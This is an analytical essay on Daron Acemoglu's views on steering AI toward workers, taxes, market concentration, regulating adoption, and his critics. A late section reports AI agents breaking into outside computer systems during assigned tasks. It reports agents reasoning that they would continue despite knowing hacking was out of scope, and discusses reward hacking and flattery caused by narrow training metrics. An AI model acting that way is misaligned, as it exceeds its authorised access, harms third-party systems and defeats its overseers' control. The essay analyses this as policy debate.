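The best case for redirecting technology concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a premium economists call a rent. Suppose a technician earns $40 an hour but could earn only $30 in another job, and a machine can do the same work for $35. The firm saves $5 an hour by automating, but the technician loses $10, so together they are $5 worse off. The economy has spent $35 to replace labor worth $30. This is a market failure, and Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms target high-rent tasks for automation. Managers may also automate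 to weaken a union, which causes the same kind of loss if the machine costs more than the labor it replaces is worth elsewhere.

AI companies have learned to build and sell automation, and start-ups design products that those companies will buy. Firms ordinarily specialize in what they do well, so this path dependence is a market failure only if each firm's research makes the next firm's research in the same direction cheaper, leaving no single firm with a reason to pay for a new direction, or if dominant companies can keep rivals out.

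Ideology fits the definition least well. If AI researchers are so devoted to AGI that they overlook profitable tools for electricians, a competitor can make money by selling those tools. This devotion can do lasting damage only where competition is weak or the tools take years of research that nobody will fund.

Elsewhere in the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues also note that when many people in one place lose their jobs, early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse increase. A firm deciding whether to automate does not pay for these harms, just as a factory may not pay for its pollution. This is a reason to discourage sudden job losses, whatever causes them, but only indirectly a reason to subsidize new tasks.

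### The nine policy directions

Acemoglu and colleagues' first proposal concerns health care and education, where government is already the main customer. Public insurance pays 43% of US health spending, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Agencies could set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, and pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with its help. The second proposal is for governments to have many more AI experts of their own, whom they would need for this work. The third is to direct research grants toward tools that work well with people, and the fourth is to award some of that money through competitive prizes so that officials do not have to choose in advance which projects will succeed.

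The remaining five would change the rules companies operate under. Congress would tax labor and equipment more equally, and antitrust authorities would make room for companies with different business models. Workers would have more say in how employers use AI, including limits on surveillance. The law would give people more control over the use of their work to train AI that may replace them. States would loosen licensing rules, such as those that stop a nurse practitioner with good tools from doing some of a doctor's work.

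The tax proposal has the clearest economic logic. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo argued in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that firms pay much more tax when they hire people than when they buy software to replace them. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 before tax and software that does the same job costs $55,000. With a 25% tax on labor and a 5% tax on software, the firm pays $62,500 for the worker and $57,750 for the software. It buys the software, although that uses $5,000 more in real resources. If the tax rates were equal, it would keep the worker. The difference in tax rates therefore causes the kind of so-so automation that Acemoglu objects to.

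The effect on workers would depend on how Congress equalized the rates. In Acemoglu's model, automation is more likely to lower wages when capital is costly to expand, so a higher tax on all equipment could hurt the workers it was meant to protect. Lower taxes on labor would avoid this, but the government would have to find the revenue elsewhere. Either change would also treat the mechanic's Assistant and the Automator alike, since both are software. Tax reform could therefore stop wasteful automation without doing much to create new tasks.

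On Conversations with Tyler in July 2026, Acemoglu said the first step is to change the aspirations of technology companies and entrepreneurs, with public policy playing "a supporting role." He does not propose licensing AI according to its effect on jobs. When Cowen asked whether a regulator would have to inspect how each company uses AI and decide if it helps workers, Acemoglu said he had never argued for that and did not believe in it.

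That order makes sense if the main problem is ideology, but less sense if it is incentives, because an employer who can profit by automating a well-paid job will still want to do so after the developer changes their views. The stronger parts of the market-failure argument imply that policy must play more than a supporting role.

### The critics

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Such AI is supposed to spread capabilities to more workers and also make expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable because it is scarce. Gans points out that education has the same effect as technology that levels expertise. Universal schooling ended the large advantage held by the few who could read and write, yet nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers.

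Acemoglu and colleagues answer the first point by arguing that a new task raises demand for expertise, so expertise can become more valuable even as more people acquire it, at least until supply catches up. On education, they call the effect of leveling technologies on workers ambiguous rather than harmful, and their proposal to loosen licensing would encourage such technologies. They also say that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" do not always mean the same thing.

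Despite that concession, much of Gans's criticism still holds. Ride-hailing apps opened driving jobs to millions of people, while the average pay of taxi drivers and chauffeurs fell from 67% of the US average in 2000 to 55% in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues do not count the apps as pro-worker, although they acknowledge the gains to new drivers and customers. A government that used their definition to decide what to subsidize would favor spacecraft mechanics over a tool that let many poorer people enter a trade. It would do better to ask directly who gains, who loses and by how much.

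Gans also calls the nine policies a "laundry list" with no clear connection to a bias in the market. This is only partly fair, because tax reform, antitrust, licensing reform and payment for training data each address a distortion that the paper identifies. The case for more AI experts in government is more general. The paper also does not measure the size of any of these distortions, so it gives no basis for setting the size of a subsidy or tax change.

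*The Economist* attacked Acemoglu's whole career in August 2026, in *The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing*. It complained that *Power and Progress* plays down the far more compelling fact that technical progress has made the average person many times richer. Smith quotes the article's most hostile line, in which an unnamed economist says Acemoglu uses his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed."

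Acemoglu replied to The Economist's critique in a letter. According to Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026), he asked whether the magazine would print a letter claiming that most people, after a few drinks, tell him The Economist is no longer worth subscribing to. Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, reports that he closed by saying that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, its own critique was the unconvincing one. Eran Yashiv, an economist at Tel Aviv University, argued in a commentary reprinted by the Dhaka Courier that the real dispute is over whether AI companies or the public should set the technology's direction.

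These complaints about anonymous sources are fair, but they don't answer the point about long-run prosperity. Acemoglu and Johnson give a better reply in the 2024 article on cotton workers, where they accept that industrialization eventually made people much better off and quote an estimate that wages took longer than an average working life to catch up. So they disagree with *The Economist* about whether policy could shorten the wait. The quoted remark about failed populism doesn't mention any policy, and research prizes and looser licensing are hardly populist.

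From the left, Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* defends Acemoglu against The Economist but calls his proposals "all too vague." Yashiv's commentary lists specific measures, from equal tax treatment to limits on workplace surveillance, so the topics are not vague, but the proposals do lack detail. The 2026 paper proposes no tax rate, budget or legal text, and it does not identify which of the nine directions matters most.

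### Evidence that steering works

The best-measured tool in the 2026 paper is a chatbot that converts speech to text and back. A Chinese delivery platform built it in 2024 for workers with hearing impairments, who had trouble phoning customers. These workers had been getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The tool closed that gap, and they went on to outperform other drivers. This is a real gain for people with few alternatives, but the tool helped them do an existing task, so by the paper's categories it is closer to leveling than to new work.

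Schneider Electric's AI assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halved the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. This saves labor, but Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no data on its effect on wages. They expect the assistant to increase demand for electricians, but it could also increase the number of people able to do the work.

Governments can speed up the adoption of a technology. After a 2009 law introduced payments for US hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that didn't, the share with such records rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in under a decade. Changing how a technology affects jobs is harder. Acemoglu's research on birth rates suggests that inventors respond to a scarcity of workers, so it is plausible that they would respond to taxes too. But the response he found was more labor-saving technology, the opposite of the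 kind advocated in the 2026 paper.

A trial could test the market-failure argument. Researchers would give some repair companies a tool like the Automator and others a tool like the Assistant, both built on the same model, and follow the companies for several years. They would record profits, the range of repairs, and the pay of new and experienced mechanics. If the Assistant created more total value but companies still preferred the Automator because it cut wages, that would be strong evidence of a market failure. If the Automator did the job better for less, the case for the Assistant would rest on fairness to mechanics.

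To test a policy, researchers would need a change that affects some places or industries before others, such as a lower tax on labor or higher payments for nurses who use AI. They could track the results with the patent and job-title measures from *New Frontiers*. If the policy works, the mix of patents should first shift toward technologies that complement workers, and new job titles and higher pay should follow in the same occupations.

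## Who should control AI, and how it should be regulated

A handful of companies now choose the direction of AI, and Acemoglu objects to this on political as well as economic grounds. His 2026 book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, draws on an idea of freedom called nondomination, which requires protection from those with much more power than oneself. By that standard, a company can have too much power even if its products are cheap and its customers are happy.

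### Large models and concentrated power

On Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said that the large language model approach is centralizing in philosophy and practice. Developers gather all the data they can and train one model to do everything. If a law firm, a school and a newspaper all use that model, they depend on one company's decisions about what the model should aim for and refuse to do. In a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) published in translation, he added that the largest technology companies still follow their old business model of selling software and advertising, and that concentrated markets keep out newcomers who might try something else.

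Cowen replied that many large American corporations already use open models, often Chinese ones, which anyone can download and run. Some people estimate that these models are only nine months behind the best proprietary ones. Because the competition is that close, Cowen expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics.

Acemoglu said he goes back and forth on whether the model makers will dominate. He put the chance that they won't, because competitors can cheaply copy a model by training on its outputs, at "30 percent or so", and admitted he was making the number up. When Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%, Acemoglu argued that neither the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic nor the rivalry between the United States and China makes much sense unless the winner takes most of the market.

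High valuations reflect what investors expect, and investors can overpay for a business that turns out to be competitive. But even in Acemoglu's 30% scenario, model makers could lose power without the public gaining it, because the largest profits go to chip makers such as Nvidia or to companies that build applications.

A few more years of competition should mostly show whether model makers can keep their prices and profits high. Cowen and Acemoglu would still disagree if prices collapsed, because Cowen thinks it is mostly good for everyone to draw on the same pool of knowledge, while Acemoglu believes a free society needs decentralization. Even an open copy of a model keeps many of its developer's choices unless somebody retrains it.

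Acemoglu would prefer models built for particular fields on high-quality data, and he says such models are more common in China than in the United States. A group of hospitals might run one for diagnosis and be accountable for how it works. This would spread control only if specialized models can keep up with general ones, because otherwise hospitals will buy the general model.

### Harmful new tasks

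New tasks are the hopeful part of Acemoglu's theory, but he expects some of the tasks AI creates to be harmful. The examples in his 2024 growth paper include designing algorithms that manipulate people online and making social media more addictive. GDP includes this work because it measures spending, whether or not the spending makes anyone better off. If households buy software to protect themselves from AI-written scams, GDP rises, but they are no safer than before the scams began.

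Acemoglu illustrates how large the problem could be with a calculation he presents as speculative. It uses an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), who asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To quit alone, students wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, an average of $53. But they were willing to pay $28 and $10, an average of $19, to have everyone quit, themselves included. Many students used the apps because everyone else did, and would have preferred that nobody used them.

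On these figures, an app that seems to be worth $53 to each user leaves that user $19 worse off. The ratio gives the welfare loss for each dollar of apparent benefit:

19 / 53 = 0.36

If harmful tasks of this kind add 2% to GDP, the loss is then

0.36 × 2% = 0.72%

That is about as large as the entire 0.66% productivity gain he expects from AI over ten years.

The student experiment determines both the size of the welfare loss and whether there is a loss at all. If the average user would pay $5 instead of $19 to be rid of the apps, the loss would shrink to 0.19%, and if users were glad that the apps existed, it would become a gain. Students may feel more pressure to join in than older adults do, and their feelings about Instagram reveal little about how much harm fraud or political manipulation does. For these apps, GDP mostly records what advertisers pay, not the $53. The 2% is an assumption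 about activities that AI may or may not create. The calculation shows that GDP can rise while people become worse off, but not that AI will have this effect.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a harm that AI could cause even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. In its model, people's own efforts to learn also add to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who solves a problem and posts the answer helps the next programmer, while one who gets the answer privately from an AI agent does not. If the agents become accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own effort in response, general knowledge can eventually disappear even though the personal advice remains good. More accurate advice therefore makes society worse off beyond some point. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model, which makes them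 a safer policy than deliberately limiting accuracy.

### Feeds, advertising and data

Acemoglu's simplest proposal for social media is to return to feeds that show posts from friends and outlets the user has chosen, in chronological order. He accepts that TikTok could not exist under this rule. He told Cowen that he would like to be a free speech absolutist and does not see the rule as a limit on speech, because people could still say whatever they wanted. The rule would apply to companies that use other people's words to exploit a reader's weaknesses.

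Cowen objected that publishers had spread Marx and Lenin for decades, with consequences far worse than those of social media, yet we don't restrict printing. Acemoglu answered that the printing press contributed to the wars of religion when it was new and that societies took time to adapt to it. He said he might change his mind about algorithms in ten years if schools and social norms adapt.

The evidence on chronological feeds is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to such feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but they saw more political and untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. The rule is therefore easier to defend as a way to reduce compulsive use than as a way to reduce polarization, although an experiment on some users cannot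 show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

His July essay also calls for a tax on digital advertising, to weaken the hold of the dominant companies. In a 2024 policy memo, he and Johnson proposed a 50% tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. The threshold would spare small companies, and the tax would make subscriptions more attractive to large ones. But a large company that still relied on advertising would keep half of every extra dollar, so it would still have much the same reason to hold people's attention. The tax could change which business models survive, but it would do less than the rule on feeds to change how existing platforms work.

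The same essay proposes a market in which experts would be paid for creating high-quality data. This would support the specialized models Acemoglu prefers, since a small company could buy the records of experienced electricians without building a platform with a billion users. His earlier research with Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar explains why an ordinary market might not work. One person's data often reveals much about other people. If a company can learn most of what an electrician knows from that electrician's colleagues, it has little reason to pay for one more set of records, and each electrician will sell cheaply. Electricians would probably have to bargain as a group to get a good price.

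### When to slow adoption

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, an economist then at MIT, argue more generally for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but it might cause serious harm. Society learns over time whether it does. If the harm appears, some industries will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

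A made-up example with two years shows why waiting can pay. Suppose the technology brings an industry a benefit of 10 in each year that it is safe to use. There is a 20% chance that a serious harm comes to light after the first year. An industry that already depends on the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it, in which case it suffers damage of 120. The expected values are:

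Adopt now: 10 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 0.5 × 120) = 6

Wait a year: 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting is worth more than adopting now, and adopting now is worth more than never adopting. If the industry could always switch back, adopting now would be worth 18, more than waiting would be.

In the full model, it is usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as time passes without a disaster and the danger looks less likely. Faster technical progress can justify slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a more powerful system then does more harm if it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage. A tax on using the technology helps, but a single rate for every industry is generally not enough, since a mistake in scheduling deliveries is easier to undo than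 one in running a power grid.

The result depends heavily on how society learns. In Acemoglu and Lensman's basic model, information arrives over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans challenged this assumption in a 2025 article in *Economic Policy*. If people discover AI's harms mainly by using it, they learn little by waiting. Faster adoption can then be safer, particularly when society can reverse it, because people find problems sooner.

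Both assumptions are partly true. Laboratory tests can show that an AI model gives dangerous instructions, but perhaps only years of ordinary use will show how it affects children's schooling. In the two-year example, a trial in a tenth of the economy would be worth 7.8 per industry on average, nearly as much as waiting, if it revealed the danger equally well. The economic models therefore agree more than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. Early use should be limited where mistakes are hard to undo, and broader where people can easily correct mistakes and learn from them.

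### Distorted intelligence

In 2021, Acemoglu wanted people to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and pay attention to the harms AI was already causing. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* rightly objected that present harms are no evidence against future ones, just as today's hurricanes are no reason to dismiss a climate famine in 2100. Acemoglu's position has become more detailed since 2021, but he still told Ramírez (2026), in *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*, that the debate over existential threats hides more immediate risks.

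During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems while trying to complete assigned tasks. Acemoglu responded in September with the essay "Distorted Intelligence," which Social Europe reprinted as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He attributes the breaches to how companies now train models, and he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

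Acemoglu blames reinforcement learning, a training method that adjusts a model to score higher on some measure, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed. These measures capture only part of what people want. A model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to cheat when it cannot finish honestly, and one rewarded for approval may learn to flatter. Acemoglu found that OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was outside their assignment, but that they would continue because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing it.

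He also suspects a deeper problem in how companies train one model on coding, then law, then mathematics. Each round changes the whole model, so every new skill could distort the others in ways nobody can foresee. The result could be a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it, though he admits that nobody can be certain of this. As a remedy, he favors simpler measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined fields such as legal work.

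The first part of this diagnosis has better support than the second. The agents' reasoning fits a system that pursues its task too narrowly, and Anthropic likewise attributed its models' breaches to recklessness in pursuing a task. His house of cards claim is harder to reconcile with AI's recent proofs of major open problems in mathematics, where models have become more capable as people demanded more. Mathematics does support his advice about measures, because a proof that passes a computer check is very hard to fake.

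Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, which is the traditional worry of AI safety research. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, an extremely capable machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The disaster comes from pursuing a badly chosen goal too well, not from any desire to rebel. Acemoglu's account of the breaches is therefore a reason to worry more about highly capable systems, unless training improves along with capability. Whether it will is the most important factual question between Acemoglu and people who fear superintelligence.

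Gans also objects to the remedy, which he describes as putting walls around the use of AI instead of guardrails in its training. He argues that if governments had required this from the start, most people would never have used AI, and only a few organizations would have been allowed to experiment with it. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as societies already do with flawed people. Gans acknowledges a stake, because a highly cautious regime would probably have ruled out his start-up, All Day TA.

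Gans's argument works well for mistakes that people can notice and correct. If a flawed AI teaching assistant gives a student a wrong answer, the teacher can fix it. The argument works less well for an agent that can break into thousands of systems before anyone reacts, because that is the kind of irreversible harm that justifies delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Limiting agents' access to things like live networks and payment systems would address that danger while leaving most of Gans's experiments alone. How much risk society should accept in return for faster discovery is partly a matter of values, so better evidence about the risk will not settle it completely.

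### Experts or voters

"Distorted Intelligence" also asks whose objectives AI should serve. Acemoglu separates this question from the danger of rogue AI, which he calls more urgent, because a model could obey its developer perfectly and still work against most people's interests. Gans agrees that the question matters. He points out that somebody always chooses what a machine-learning system is trained to achieve, and that users may not notice the biases in that choice. He cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without any public convention.

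In October 2026, Acemoglu argued on Twitter for democratic control of any technology as important as AI is supposed to be. He listed four arguments for leaving AI to experts instead. The first is that polarization has weakened democratic decision-making, and the second is that AI is too complex for most citizens to judge. The third is that competition between companies, and perhaps between the United States and China, will keep development on a good path. The fourth is that today's AI leaders are ethical enough for the public to trust them within that competition.

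Acemoglu answered the first argument by saying that societies can overcome polarization and that big decisions sometimes bring them together. This is more a hope than a prediction, since big decisions also divide societies. On complexity, he told Cowen that he values expertise but wants to avoid an insular, overconfident class of experts who look down on everyone else, and he conceded that his book could have said more about how to avoid this. Voters can have a view on whether employers should be allowed to monitor them with a model without understanding how it works, much as they vote on drug safety without knowing chemistry.

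Competition has pushed companies into what Acemoglu elsewhere calls a "breathless race," so it rewards speed and high scores at least as much as public benefit. As for trust, he notes that AI leaders have gained enormous wealth and political influence, and that their interests differ from those of American workers and people in developing countries. Even a sincere executive may misjudge what other people want.

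Whether voters or experts make better decisions about AI is partly a factual question, and the answer probably varies by decision. But Cowen and Acemoglu also disagree about whether the people who decide better should be in charge. Cowen said that the educated elite mostly know best and should decide as much as possible, as long as everyone else feels included enough not to bring down the system. Acemoglu rejects this because he does not think people can be truly free under a clear hierarchy, whether it is based on education, race or income. He would want the public to have a say even where experts would choose better.

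Acemoglu wants democratic bodies to decide the direction of AI, but he has described few institutions that could do this, and he gives public policy only a supporting role in turning AI toward workers. Legislatures could vote on his advertising tax or his rule for feeds without much technical knowledge. But experts would have to make many smaller judgments about which fields are safe for AI agents and when to open up new ones, and he has not explained how voters would hold those experts to account.
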